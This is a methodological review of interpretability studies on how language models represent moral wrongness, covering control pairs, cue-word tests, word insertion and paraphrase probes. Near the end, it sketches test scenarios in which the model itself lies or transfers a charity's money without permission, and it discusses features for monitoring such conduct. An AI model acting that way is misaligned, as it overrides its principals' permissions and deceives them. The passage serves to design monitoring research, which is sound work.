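- Does the phrase invite a judgment of anyone's action, choice or work?
- If so, how far is the difference a matter of morality, of the person's own interests, of manners, of taste and of evidence, each from 0 to 3?

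The last question uses five separate ratings rather than a forced choice, so an annotator who thinks a pair is both rude and cruel can record both.

The researchers fixed the rule for keeping a pair before they collected any ratings. At least four of the five annotators had to choose the intended version as better, and at least four had to see the intended class of standard (moral, non-moral, or none). Each annotator's highest rating determined which standard they saw, and a tie between morality and another standard counted for neither. The median moral rating had to be at least 2 for a moral pair and at most 1 for any other pair. The researchers also dropped any pair that three or more annotators flagged as unclear.

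The tie rule can reject a moral pair even when its median moral rating is the highest possible. Suppose all five annotators give a pair a moral rating of 3, but two of them also give it a 3 for self-interest. Those two don't count as seeing a moral standard, so only three of the five do, and the pair fails.

The final set had 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 other-norm and all 40 descriptive. Nine moral pairs failed because too many annotators rated another standard as high as the moral one, and six other-norm pairs failed because too few annotators saw a clearly non-moral standard. No pair was rejected because of which version annotators thought was better.

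The remaining moral pairs had a mean rating of 2.8 on the moral scale from 0 to 3, and the other-norm pairs had a mean of 0.2. Of the 107 other-norm pairs, 61 received a moral rating of 0 from all five annotators. Among the other-norm pairs, those about evidence had the highest mean moral rating, 0.5, perhaps because citing a statistic without checking it can look a little dishonest.

Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.977 on which version is better and 0.883 on the moral rating. On the class of standard, it was 0.851 with the three broad classes and 0.738 with the finer ones. It was only 0.335 on how much worse the worse version is. People agreed that mocking a child is worse than comforting one, and that this is a moral matter, but not on how bad the mocking is. Matching moral and other-norm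 pairs for severity will therefore be difficult with five raters.

Annotators confirmed self-interest as the main standard in only 15 of the 37 remaining prudence pairs, because many had the form "choosing X based on Y", which also reads as a matter of evidence. The pairs still work as non-moral controls, but only those 15 could support a claim about prudence in particular. More generally, ratings from five lay annotators can show that readers see the intended contrast, but not that it matches a philosopher's definition of the moral.

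The researchers ran every model on all 282 candidate pairs, but they used the ratings to choose the final list before looking at any results. If they had dropped pairs on which the models behaved oddly, the list would have been biased toward whatever the models already do well.

### What the controls showed about attention heads

To measure the effect of each of the ten "moral" heads in a model, the researchers ran the worse version of a pair, copied that head's output from the better version, and recorded how far the answer score moved. A head's share is its part of the summed effects of all heads on that pair. (The section on measurement explains why shares are needed.)

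The researchers also ablated all ten heads together by replacing their output with its average over all prompts, and measured how much of the gap disappeared.

| Measure | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Share on moral pairs ÷ share on other-norm pairs | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
| Gap lost on moral pairs | 23% | 18% |
| Gap lost on other-norm pairs | 28% | 21% |
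| Gap lost on descriptive pairs | 25% | 14% |

The ratios pool the 14 models and have 97.5% confidence intervals, and the losses are medians across the models. Before seeing any results, the researchers decided to treat an interval between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful preference, and one entirely above 1.5 as a strong moral preference. Both intervals fall between 0.8 and 1.25. The ratios for individual models ranged from 0.83 to 1.22 with the cue word and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it, so no model came near 1.5.

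The ratio of 0.90 differs reliably from 1, in favor of the other-norm pairs. I would not give this difference much weight, and neither do the researchers, because its direction depends on the frame.

 With "morally" but without the two example sentences, it was 1.12, a small lean the other way.

The heads are not detectors of the word "morally" either. Without that word in the prompt, they still carried four to five times the share that ten randomly chosen heads did. When the word was present, 28% of their attention at the end of the prompt fell on "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head, but their percentage was practically the same for moral and other-norm pairs.

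Differences in severity might have hidden a moral preference, so the researchers also compared moral and other-norm pairs that annotators had rated as equally severe. The ratios changed only slightly, to 0.99 and 0.90. This check is weaker than the others because the annotators agreed so little on severity.

Ablating ten random heads reduced the gap by about 1% on average, and in 10 of the 14 models the chosen heads had a larger effect than any of 20 random sets. But in two small models, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, ablating any ten heads eliminated the gap. The results for these two models show that ablation disrupts them easily, and they provide little evidence about the chosen heads.

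All these phrases came from the same few writers, so the researchers added 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgments. Half are labeled "acceptable", such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, and half "unacceptable", such as smothering a crying baby. Ablating the ten heads removed 37% to 39% of the score difference between the two halves, depending on the prompt, while ablating random heads removed 1% to 3%. The models still ranked most scenarios correctly. With one prompt, the chance that a random acceptable scenario outscored a random unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. These results show that the heads matter for text from another source, but not whether they are specifically moral, because every scenario is a moral one.

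The heads also seem to matter less when the model doesn't answer in evaluative words. When the model had to choose between the two versions as option A or option B, ablating the heads hurt performance more than ablating any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs, and in 7 on other-norm pairs.

The models can still distinguish a moral matter from a matter of manners. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", every model gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. In eight smaller models, the researchers also removed or exchanged the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to moral words. In seven of these models, this lowered the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and lowered it less or not at all on other pairs. A feature for moral wrongness could therefore exist in these models even though the heads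 serve every norm alike. The SAE features from the same project behaved differently from the heads, since most followed the word "morally", as the next section describes.

### Matched neutral sentences

Two other recent studies use different controls. Both start from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

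*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) pairs moral sentences with neutral sentences on the same topic and of similar length and syntax. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples. Automatic checks on length, similarity and keywords then filtered the pairs, as did a language model that judged the neutral sentences. The final 240 pairs include 40 for each of six moral foundations, the sixth being liberty.

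This design changes whether a text has moral content, not which verdict the conduct in it deserves. A feature that detects moral subject matter, conduct being judged, or emotional language would separate the two sentences as well as one that detects wrongness.

Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per foundation on open models from the research institute Ai2. In the smallest model, each probe classified at least 15 of 16 test sentences correctly at the first layer, where hidden states contain little context. That suggests individual words provide most of the information needed to classify the sentences, despite the keyword checks.

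The directions of the six probes had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, so they share a component. To test whether any six probes would, Reblitz-Richardson built six control probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.013.

A further test shows why each sentence needs its own neutral partner. When six non-moral probes all used the same pool of 40 neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. The arithmetic is easiest to see for probes that subtract one average hidden state from another. Let $\mathbf{m}_1$ and $\mathbf{m}_2$ be the averages for two unrelated concepts and $\mathbf{n}$ the average for the shared neutral sentences, and let all three have length 1 and be at right angles. Then

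$$\cos = \frac{(\mathbf{m}_1-\mathbf{n})\cdot(\mathbf{m}_2-\mathbf{n})}{\|\mathbf{m}_1-\mathbf{n}\|\,\|\mathbf{m}_2-\mathbf{n}\|} = \frac{\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{n}}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

The concepts have nothing in common, but both probes point away from the same neutral texts. The cosine would be 0 if each probe had its own neutral average, at right angles to everything else. An experimenter who compares several ethics features with the same neutral sentences may find a "common moral component" that only reflects how all the features differ from those sentences.

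It remains open whether the shared component is moral. Moral sentences are also emotionally charged, so the component might reflect emotion. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, a set of positive and negative emotional sentences with matched neutral partners. The probes might also share a component because the six foundations are all kinds of morality, just as probes for six sports might share one. Tense, register and the other comparison features don't belong to a single category like this, so a closer comparison would use six kinds of imprudence or bad manners.

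### Moral foundations against social norms

Of the seven studies, only *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used another kind of norm as its control. Each scenario is a single sentence, often beginning "You see", that describes either a moral violation or a breach of convention. The researchers took an established set of human-written scenarios and had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, which experts then reviewed. In a separate survey, 39 participants rated the wrongness of scenarios from both sets from 1 to 5. The means were similar, at 3.45 for the original scenarios and 3.31 for the generated ones.

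People also disapprove of breaches of convention, so this control provides stronger evidence against the judged-conduct reading than neutral sentences can. However, it covers only one non-moral norm, so a component that responds to both morality and prudence could be mistaken for a specifically moral one. The scenarios are also not minimal pairs, because a scene of someone mocking a stranger differs from one of someone breaking a convention in subject and in most of its words.

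The researchers checked for surface differences. Average length ranged from 11.9 words for social-norm scenarios to 14.7 for loyalty scenarios. An automatic sentiment tool gave the social-norm scenarios a score of +0.01, the authority scenarios −0.19 and the loyalty scenarios +0.21, so the moral scenarios were not uniformly more negative than the social-norm ones. This check depends on the tool's accuracy, however, and the positive score for stories about disloyalty suggests that the tool was scoring words such as "team" or "friend" rather than what happens in the story.

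Part of this study concerns SAE features directly, unlike the results on heads. For each foundation, the researchers took the direction that separates its scenarios from the social-norm ones and picked the ten features at each layer whose vectors were most similar to that direction. GPT-5.1 labeled the features from their top-activating texts, and human experts reviewed the labels that named a foundation.

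Many of these labels plainly describe topics. Features assigned to authority in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct include "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes" and "Mentions of assistants and assistant roles/titles". One assigned to fairness concerns the quality of evidence in medical studies. The feature with the most confident care label is for graphic descriptions of suffering and atrocity. In one of its sample passages, maggots eat a rabbit alive. Flies cause the harm, so there is no conduct to judge. Adding the selected features' vectors to the hidden state shifted the models' answers on a moral questionnaire, but a feature for the topic of suffering could plausibly do the same.

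### What each comparison leaves open

The table lists what else could explain a stronger response on the moral side of each comparison.

| Comparison | Readings still open |
|---|---|
| Worse against better version of a moral pair | The edited word, good-or-bad, judged conduct, reply preparation |
| Moral against descriptive pairs | Judged conduct, topic, the presence of a person |
| Moral against other-norm pairs | Topic, the edited words |
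| Moral against matched neutral sentences | Words, moral subject matter, emotional tone, judged conduct |
| Moral foundations against social norms | Topic, words, severity, norms other than convention |

Topic appears even in the row for other-norm pairs because it stays the same within each pair but differs between the two groups. The moral pairs are about children and medicine, and the others are about tents and hedges. This hardly matters for the heads, which showed no difference to explain. It matters a lot for a feature that responds more to the moral pairs, because the feature could be responding to their topics.

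One remedy is to write all the kinds of pair about a single subject. For the feature labeled "misuse of charity funds", a small family might look like this:

- Moral: "Counting the donations after the charity fair" → "Stealing the donations after the charity fair"
- Etiquette: "Thanking the donors after the charity fair" → "Ignoring the donors after the charity fair"
- Evidence: "Checking the total after the charity fair" → "Guessing the total after the charity fair"
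- Descriptive: "The sunshine during the charity fair" → "The downpour during the charity fair"

A detector of charity as a topic should respond about equally to all eight phrases, while a detector of moral wrongness should respond only to the theft. Raters would still have to judge the phrases first, because some may find it dishonest to guess the total or ungrateful to ignore the donors. If they do, those pairs are not clean controls.

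A feature for the word "stealing" would also pass this test. Using several families with different wrongs makes that explanation less likely. Liga and colleagues went further and wrote 73 pairs whose edits are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as replacing "with" with "without". To distinguish the worse version in such pairs, the model has to combine the edited word with the rest of the phrase.

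## Testing whether a feature follows a word

A feature can respond more to moral pairs than to well-matched controls and still be a word detector. The word may belong to the phrase, like "stealing", or to the frame, like "morally". Four tests distinguish a response to a word from a response to moral content:

| Test | What the experimenter does | Word detector | Detector of moral wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
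| Frame exchange | Gives moral phrases the ending of neutral ones, and the reverse | follows the ending | follows the moral phrases |
| Cue removal or replacement | Drops "morally", or writes "socially" instead | activation falls | no change |
| Word insertion | Puts "disgraceful" into a text about gardening | becomes active | stays inactive |
| Paraphrase | Describes the same wrong in other words | becomes inactive | stays active |

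Only frame exchange and cue replacement have been tested directly on SAE features selected on moral texts. The main study of word insertion is about reasoning features, and the paraphrase results are for probes.

### Exchanging the frame

Liga and colleagues began with a conventional search for moral features in 14 dictionaries. They compared their earlier moral pairs with 105 neutral pairs on subjects such as the weather, and kept every feature whose activation changed significantly more between the two versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair. This gave 37 to 222 features per dictionary. Counted at the same effect size, the neutral comparison yielded 3.9 to 18.4 times as many features as a comparison of the moral pairs with other-norm pairs. Most of the features from the neutral comparison may therefore respond to conduct being judged, which moral and other-norm pairs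 share and neutral pairs lack.

However, the moral and other-norm prompts also shared the ending "is morally", while most of the neutral prompts ended in "is typically". The researchers therefore swapped the prompts' last words and measured the 91 features from one dictionary, at layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows the features' average activation at the last token.

| Phrase | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
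|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Other-norm phrases ending in "morally" averaged 0.108, barely more than neutral phrases with the same ending. By the formulas used for the texts about Nora, the main effect of the ending is

$$\frac{0.150+0.096}{2}-\frac{0.007+0.001}{2}=0.119$$

and the main effect of the phrase is 0.030, about a quarter as large. The ratio of feature counts had mostly measured the frame.

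The phrase still makes a small difference, 0.054 when the prompt ends in "morally" and 0.006 when it does not. An activation threshold could cause this interaction, as in the earlier ReLU example. The averages could also hide a few features that remain active on moral phrases in either frame, so an experimenter interested in one feature should look at that feature's four values.

Without the exchange, the features would have looked highly selective, because 63% to 95% of them, depending on the dictionary, were inactive on every neutral prompt.

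### Removing the cue word in 14 dictionaries

The exchange covered one dictionary and used the same phrases used to select the features. Liga and colleagues then tested the selected features of all 14 dictionaries on the new pairs, with and without "morally". They decided in advance to compare the average activation on descriptive and moral phrases when "morally" was present. A ratio above 0.5 would mean that the features follow the frame, and a ratio below 0.5 would mean that they follow the content.

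The ratio ranged from 0.70 to 0.99 across the dictionaries. The features were almost as active on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a moral phrase with the same ending. Without the cue word, their activation on moral phrases fell to 1–33% of its previous value.

The three highest ratios, all 0.98 or 0.99, come from dictionaries at the first layer, where a word detector is expected because the hidden state at "morally" mostly reflects that token. The other 11 dictionaries are more informative. Their ratios range from 0.70 to 0.92, so descriptive phrases produced 8% to 30% less activation than moral ones. The content therefore has some influence, though much less than the word.

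Ablation produced similar results. In Llama 3.1 8B with the cue word, removing the selected features reduced the gap on moral pairs by 0.27 more than removing random features did. It also reduced the gap on other-norm pairs by 0.19 and on descriptive pairs by 0.10. In several other dictionaries, the gap grew instead. Without the cue word, the effect was within 0.05 of zero in 13 of the 14 dictionaries. The exact effect sizes are unreliable because the selected features were more active than the random ones, so removing them changed the hidden state more.

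The choice of comparison texts largely determined what kind of feature the search found. The smaller sets, which the researchers had selected by comparing moral with other-norm pairs in the same frame, responded differently to the new pairs. In 11 dictionaries, descriptive phrases with "morally" activated them only 9% to 40% as much as moral phrases did. These features favor moral content, but removing them had no measurable effect on the gap in 13 of the 14 dictionaries. An experimenter who wants candidate features for moral content should therefore keep the frame constant from the first search, not only in the final test.

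### A distinction that appears with the cue word

One result from the same study suggests the opposite. Liga and colleagues searched the new pairs for features that separate moral from other-norm pairs, this time comparing how much each feature's activation changed between the two versions of a pair. Any two groups of pairs differ in something, so some features will always separate them. To find out how many to expect, they also divided the four other kinds of norm two against two, for instance prudence and etiquette against taste and evidence. There are three such splits. If morality is just one more kind of norm, comparing moral with other-norm pairs should yield about as many features as these splits do.

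The moral comparison yielded more features than every split in 12 of the 14 dictionaries with the cue word, but in only 3 without it. At layer 11 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the moral comparison gave an average of 59.5 features with the cue word, against 19.4 for the best split. Without the cue word, the figures were 32.0 and 49.1, respectively.

The count of 12 overstates the evidence somewhat. Two of the 12 are first-layer dictionaries with averages of 0.2 against 0.1 and 0.3 against 0.1, so they contain almost no such features. The margin in Llama 3.1 8B was narrow, at 7.3 against 6.5. But most of the remaining differences are large, and a simple detector of "morally" can't explain them, because the word is equally present in both versions of every pair and in both groups.

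Some of the new features respond to moral vocabulary in the phrases, such as "stealing" or "torture", a few respond to abstract ideas such as injustice, and many respond to function words and punctuation. To test whether the new features affect the model's judgment, the researchers selected features on half of the pairs and removed them while the model judged the other half. Without the cue word, removing them reduced the gap on moral pairs by 0.01 to 0.06 (5% to 10% of the gap) in 4 of 10 dictionaries, and reduced the gap on other-norm pairs by at most 0.02. With the cue word, removing them had such an effect in only 2 of the 10 dictionaries. When the researchers selected and tested features on the same pairs, the effects were about twice as large, so separate halves are necessary to avoid overstating them.

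Moral pairs separate from other pairs in more dictionaries when the cue word is present, but removing the features has a specifically moral effect in more dictionaries when it is absent. That effect is small, but it is evidence that something in the hidden state matters more for moral pairs than for others. That something could still be the negative tone of words such as "torture".

### Replacing and moving the cue word

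If features respond to "morally", they might be responding to the exact word, to its meaning, or to any adverb that introduces a judgment. Liga and colleagues tested four more frames to distinguish these possibilities. The middle column shows how strongly the features from the original neutral comparison activate on moral phrases in each frame, relative to "is morally". Each value is the median across the ten dictionaries at layer 7 or deeper. The last column counts the dictionaries in which the test just described separates moral pairs from other-norm pairs.

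| Frame | Relative activation | Moral pairs stand apart |
|---|---|---|
| … is morally | 1 | 12 of 14 |
| … is ethically | 0.79 | 7 of 14 |
| … is socially | 0.50 | 2 of 14 |
| … is logically | 0.31 | 0 of 14 |
| Morally speaking, … is | 0.18 | 9 of 14 |
| … is | 0.16 | 3 of 14 |

In the deeper layers, the features from the neutral comparison responded to "ethically" almost as strongly as to "morally", and half as strongly to "socially", so they are not limited to one spelling. With "ethically", they were again nearly as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. At the first layer, the features barely responded to "ethically". The Llama and Qwen tokenizers split this word into "eth" and "ically", and a feature that responds to the token "morally" is unlikely to respond to "ically".

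The position of a cue word matters as much as its meaning. When "Morally speaking" opens the sentence, activation at the final "is" is barely higher than it is without a cue. The researchers read activations only at the last token, so the same features may well have been active earlier, at "Morally". An experimenter who moves a cue word should record activations at every token, because a feature that detects the word may no longer be active at the last one.

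The separation of moral from other-norm pairs, however, remains in 9 dictionaries when the cue opens the sentence, so it does not depend on reading the features at the moral word. A moral cue seems to change how the model represents the phrase that follows it.

This change might occur because the cue brings out information about moral content, or simply because the cue suits the moral pairs best. "Comforting a crying child is morally" has an obvious continuation, while "The taste of ripe strawberries is morally" does not. The models' answers reflect this difference. With "morally", the median gap was 1.00 on moral pairs, 0.69 on other-norm pairs and 0.37 on descriptive pairs. Without it, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. A feature that reflects how strongly the model favours an answer would therefore separate moral pairs better with the cue word, even if the feature had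 nothing to do with morality.

To decide between these explanations, Liga and colleagues needed a non-moral cue that suits another kind of norm. They chose "logically" for the evidence pairs, but it did not make the answers to those pairs more distinct than the answers to the other norms in any of the seven models. They then tried "socially", which suited the etiquette pairs in all seven. The planned comparison would count only if moral pairs stood apart in at least four more dictionaries with "morally" than with no cue. In this smaller test, with 22 pairs per group, the difference was three, so the comparison did not count.

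The raw counts suggest that fit is part of the explanation. The etiquette pairs stood apart from the other norms in 5 of the 14 dictionaries when the cue was "socially", and in none when the cue was "morally", "logically" or absent. A well-suited cue can therefore make a non-moral norm stand out too. It remains unclear whether "morally" has any effect beyond this.

### Inserting suspect words into unrelated text

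Cue removal tests whether a feature needs a word. Word insertion tests whether the word is enough. Ma and colleagues developed a systematic version for their candidate reasoning features:

1. They ran 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts through a model, each cut to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text.
2. They selected the 100 features with the largest standardized difference between the two groups.
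3. For each feature, they ranked the tokens and short word sequences in the reasoning texts by average activation.
4. They inserted a few of the top-ranked items into 500 ordinary texts and compared the results with 500 unaltered ones.

They inserted the material in eight ways. Some methods placed three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. Others inserted two- or three-word sequences, or a token along with the words that often precede it.

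The measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{inserted}}-\bar{a}_{\text{unaltered}}}{s}$$

If the average activation rises from 1.0 to 2.2 and the standard deviation is 1.5 (invented numbers), $d$ is 0.8. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its largest effect among the eight methods. The last column gives the range across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset.

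| Class | Effect of insertion | Share of the 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \geq 0.8$ | 23% to 66% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \leq d < 0.8$ | 6% to 16% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \leq d < 0.5$ | 14% to 25% |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ or not significant | 10% to 55% |

The figure of 45% to 90% for features that respond to inserted tokens combines the first three classes, so it includes features that respond only slightly. The results also vary by model. In two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 43% to 56% of features responded at all, and only 1% to 8% were in the strongest class.

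Mean activation can overstate the effect of inserting tokens. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the best insertion for each feature raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. Inserted tokens seem to reproduce the strongest activations much better than the typical ones.

The comparison texts were unaltered, so part of the effect might come from stray words disrupting the text. Inserting the same number of equally rare, unrelated words in the same places would measure that part.

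### Searching for counterexamples

Some features don't respond to a few inserted tokens because they follow a longer pattern of wording. For these features, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. The model received each feature's top tokens and the texts that activated the feature most strongly, and proposed a description of the pattern. It then wrote texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning texts to avoid the pattern.

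A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation on it exceeded half the maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three of each or after ten rounds. In the main experiments, the search covered 248 features, and none met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

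One of these features was active on step-by-step calculations and on instructions for packing china, but on the latter only if they included words such as "separately" and "individually". Another responded to a combination of "I", "first" and adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". A test that inserted a single word would probably have missed both patterns.

The individual counterexamples are less clear-cut than the total. One of them, planning how to pack china, arguably involves some reasoning. Some paraphrases also removed more than the wording. One accepted false negative was a general remark that powers of ten simplify large multiplications, with no multiplication worked out. Since the search rejected every feature it examined, anyone who borrows it should also run it on a feature whose meaning is well established. If that feature is rejected too, the criteria are too strict.

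### Why sparsity favors recurring words

The example in the section on rival readings used a reasoning signal spread evenly over 100 directions, which the penalty for activity removed completely. Ma and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the signal is random and some directions receive more of it than others. They write the hidden state as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

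where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring word and $\mathbf{g}$ is a random vector over $m$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. They assume an ideal dictionary that contains one feature for each direction, all at right angles. As before, the penalty takes only $\lambda/2$ off the word's weight. The average squared length that remains of the other part is at most

$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

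With the values from the earlier example, $a = b = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the word keeps 56% of its squared length, however large $m$ is. The varied part keeps at most 29% when it covers 25 directions, 1.4% when it covers 100, and less than a millionth when it covers 400.

Most of the moral features described above come from TopK dictionaries, which keep the $K$ largest activations and have no such penalty. For these, Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving fraction of the varied part is at most

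$$\frac{K}{m}\big(2\ln(2m)+2\big)$$

This limit is much weaker. The hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B have 2,048 dimensions, so $m$ can't exceed 2,047 and the limit for $K = 64$ is 58%. For $K = 128$, which some of the dictionaries use, it exceeds 100% and excludes nothing. The limit is also loose, because the 64 largest of 2,047 random coordinates hold about 20% of the squared length on average, and the 128 largest about 32%. Sparsity still favors the word in such a dictionary, but by much less than under the penalty.

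The argument also assumes that the behavior has no stable direction of its own, which may be wrong for evaluation in general. Liga and colleagues computed the average difference between the better and worse versions of other-norm pairs and added this direction to the hidden state. This raised the answer score for moral, other-norm and descriptive pairs in all 14 models. An SAE could represent such a direction as efficiently as it represents a word. The difference between moral wrongness and other kinds of badness may be more varied, in which case the theorem would apply to that difference.

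### Adapting insertion to ethics features

Researchers can use the insertion procedure, the effect-size classes and the search for counterexamples on ethics features with few changes. The percentages describe features selected on reasoning text in particular models, so they don't apply to ethics features.

Adding a moral word to a text can also add a moral evaluation, a problem that mostly does not arise with reasoning features. The token "wait" does not turn a web page into reasoning, but "disgraceful" can introduce a condemnation into a text about gardening. If an ethics feature then becomes active, it might be responding to the word or to the evaluation. As with the texts about Nora, uses of the word without an evaluation help to separate the two. "The parcel went to the wrong address" contains "wrong" without accusing anyone, and a spelling list can contain "disgraceful" without applying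 it to anything.

Inserting words can't by itself confirm that a feature detects moral wrongness. A feature that ignores every inserted word may still follow a topic, a writing style or a phrase the experimenter did not think to insert. A feature that detects wrongness must also respond to wrongs described without any of the suspect words.

### Paraphrasing the wrong

A paraphrase test needs several descriptions of the same wrong and an innocent counterpart for each. The activations in this table are invented.

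| Wrongful version | Innocent version | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora took the charity's money without permission. | Nora banked the charity's money as instructed. | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Nora moved the donations into her own account and told nobody. | Nora moved the donations into the charity's account and told the treasurer. | 7, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The raffle takings went home in Nora's handbag and stayed there. | The raffle takings went home in Nora's handbag and reached the bank on Monday. | 8, 0 | 0, 0 |

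The two features look identical when only the first wording is tested. Across all three wordings, Feature A responds whenever the wrong is described, although it could still be a theft detector. Feature B probably responds to the phrase "without permission". This comparison assumes that all three wrongful versions describe the same wrong, which needs checking first, because a fall in activation might otherwise reflect a milder moral judgment.

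Some evidence suggests that ethics probes fail this kind of test. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on ETHICS benchmark scenarios for five approaches to ethics: duties, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense. They used six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3.3 70B, probe accuracy ranged from 84% for consequences to 95% for virtue. When the researchers reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. They concluded that the probes rely partly on the benchmark's wording, but they give no correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how much.

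Differences between the prompts could also explain some of the results. Each approach had its own style of scenario and its own question, such as whether a scenario should occur or whether it is just. A probe trained on common sense scored 51% on justice, close to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of distinct ethical representations, but the probe may have failed partly because the question and the style of scenario changed. Swapping the questions between the sets of scenarios, as in the frame exchange for "morally" and "typically", would show how much of the failure comes from the question.

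When the researchers added the probes' directions to the hidden states, the models' preference for answer A or B changed, but their ethical accuracy did not improve. This suggests that the probes had partly learned which letter the model was about to write. In the prompts about consequences, the label was whether the preferable scenario was A or B, so it always matched the letter of the correct answer. Randomizing the order of the scenarios can't separate the label from the letter, because both change with the order. To separate them, the experimenter has to label each scenario by its content, for example as wrongful or innocent, and vary which letter stands for "wrong".

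## Varying who speaks and who acts

Most of the texts about Nora describe her conduct from an observer's point of view. A language model also processes confessions and accusations, and in a chat it generates part of the text. This makes it easy to confuse the person who does wrong, the person who speaks about it, and the model that produces the reply. A feature labeled "deception" could be active because a user mentions a lie, a character tells one, or the model is lying.

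### One theft in four forms

The same theft can appear in a chat in at least four forms, and each form changes more than the speaker.

| Form | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A user writes, "Nora took the charity's money without permission." | Nothing (starting point) |
| Confession | A user writes, "I took the charity's money without permission." | "Nora" becomes "I", and the model now has to answer the wrongdoer |
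| Accusation | A user writes to the model, "You took the charity's money without permission." | "Nora" becomes "you", and the likely reply is a denial or an apology |
| The model's own deed | The model keeps the charity's accounts and transfers the money elsewhere without permission | The text moves to the model's turn, and a transfer command replaces the description |

A feature for first-person pronouns would separate the confession from the report as well as a feature for guilt would. In a narrated text, the experimenter can change the speaker and keep the pronoun:

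- Confession: "The committee asked about Nora. Nora told them that she had taken the charity's money without permission."
- Accusation: "The committee asked about Nora. Omar told them that she had taken the charity's money without permission."

The two versions differ in only one name, and "she" refers to Nora in both. Omar should be the thief in half the scenarios, so that neither name always goes with a confession. The theft is still more certain in the confession, because people seldom confess to thefts they did not commit, while an accusation may be false. Adding "The bank records confirmed it" to both versions makes the theft about equally certain, and the activation should be read after that sentence.

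A transfer command issued by the model shares few words with a sentence describing a transfer, so the two are not closely matched. A better comparison keeps the command identical and varies whether the model has permission. Earlier in the conversation, the treasurer approves the transfer in one version and forbids it in the other. The experimenter then measures the feature's activation on the command.

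### Whose emotion and whose turn

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses a design that systematically separates speakers, though it studies emotions. The researchers averaged Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states over texts that convey an emotion, then subtracted the average over all emotions to get a vector for that emotion. The design is worth borrowing, but the findings may not hold for ethics features, because these vectors are not SAE features and an emotion is not a moral verdict.

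For the speaker experiment, a language model wrote dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. The writing model had to make both emotions evident without naming them. The researchers then computed four vectors for each of 171 emotions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was (the person's or the assistant's) and whose turn the hidden states came from.

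The random assignment is essential. If angry users had always been paired with an apologetic assistant, the dialogues with an angry user would be the same as those with an apologetic assistant, and the vectors for "the user is angry" and "the assistant is sorry" would be identical in any given turn.

The four vectors formed two groups, nearly at right angles to each other. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the user or the assistant was speaking. The two vectors for the emotion of whoever was not speaking were also similar to each other. The model therefore seems to represent the emotions of the "present speaker" and the "other speaker" separately, whichever of them is the assistant. Replacing the names "Human" and "Assistant" with generic ones produced very similar vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction reserved for the assistant, although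 they can't rule out one that their method missed.

An experimenter can build the same grid for wrongdoing. The table shows how four kinds of feature would respond depending on whether the user or the assistant had taken the charity's money.

| Wrongdoer | Turn where activation is read | Present speaker's wrong | Other speaker's wrong | Assistant's wrong | Anyone's wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
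| User | User's | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| User | Assistant's | inactive | active | inactive | active |
| Assistant | User's | inactive | active | active | active |
| Assistant | Assistant's | active | inactive | active | active |

Someone who reads activations only in the assistant's turn sees only the second and fourth rows, where a feature for the current speaker's wrongdoing looks the same as a feature for the assistant's wrongdoing. The difference matters for monitoring a model, because the speaker feature would also be active whenever a user confesses.

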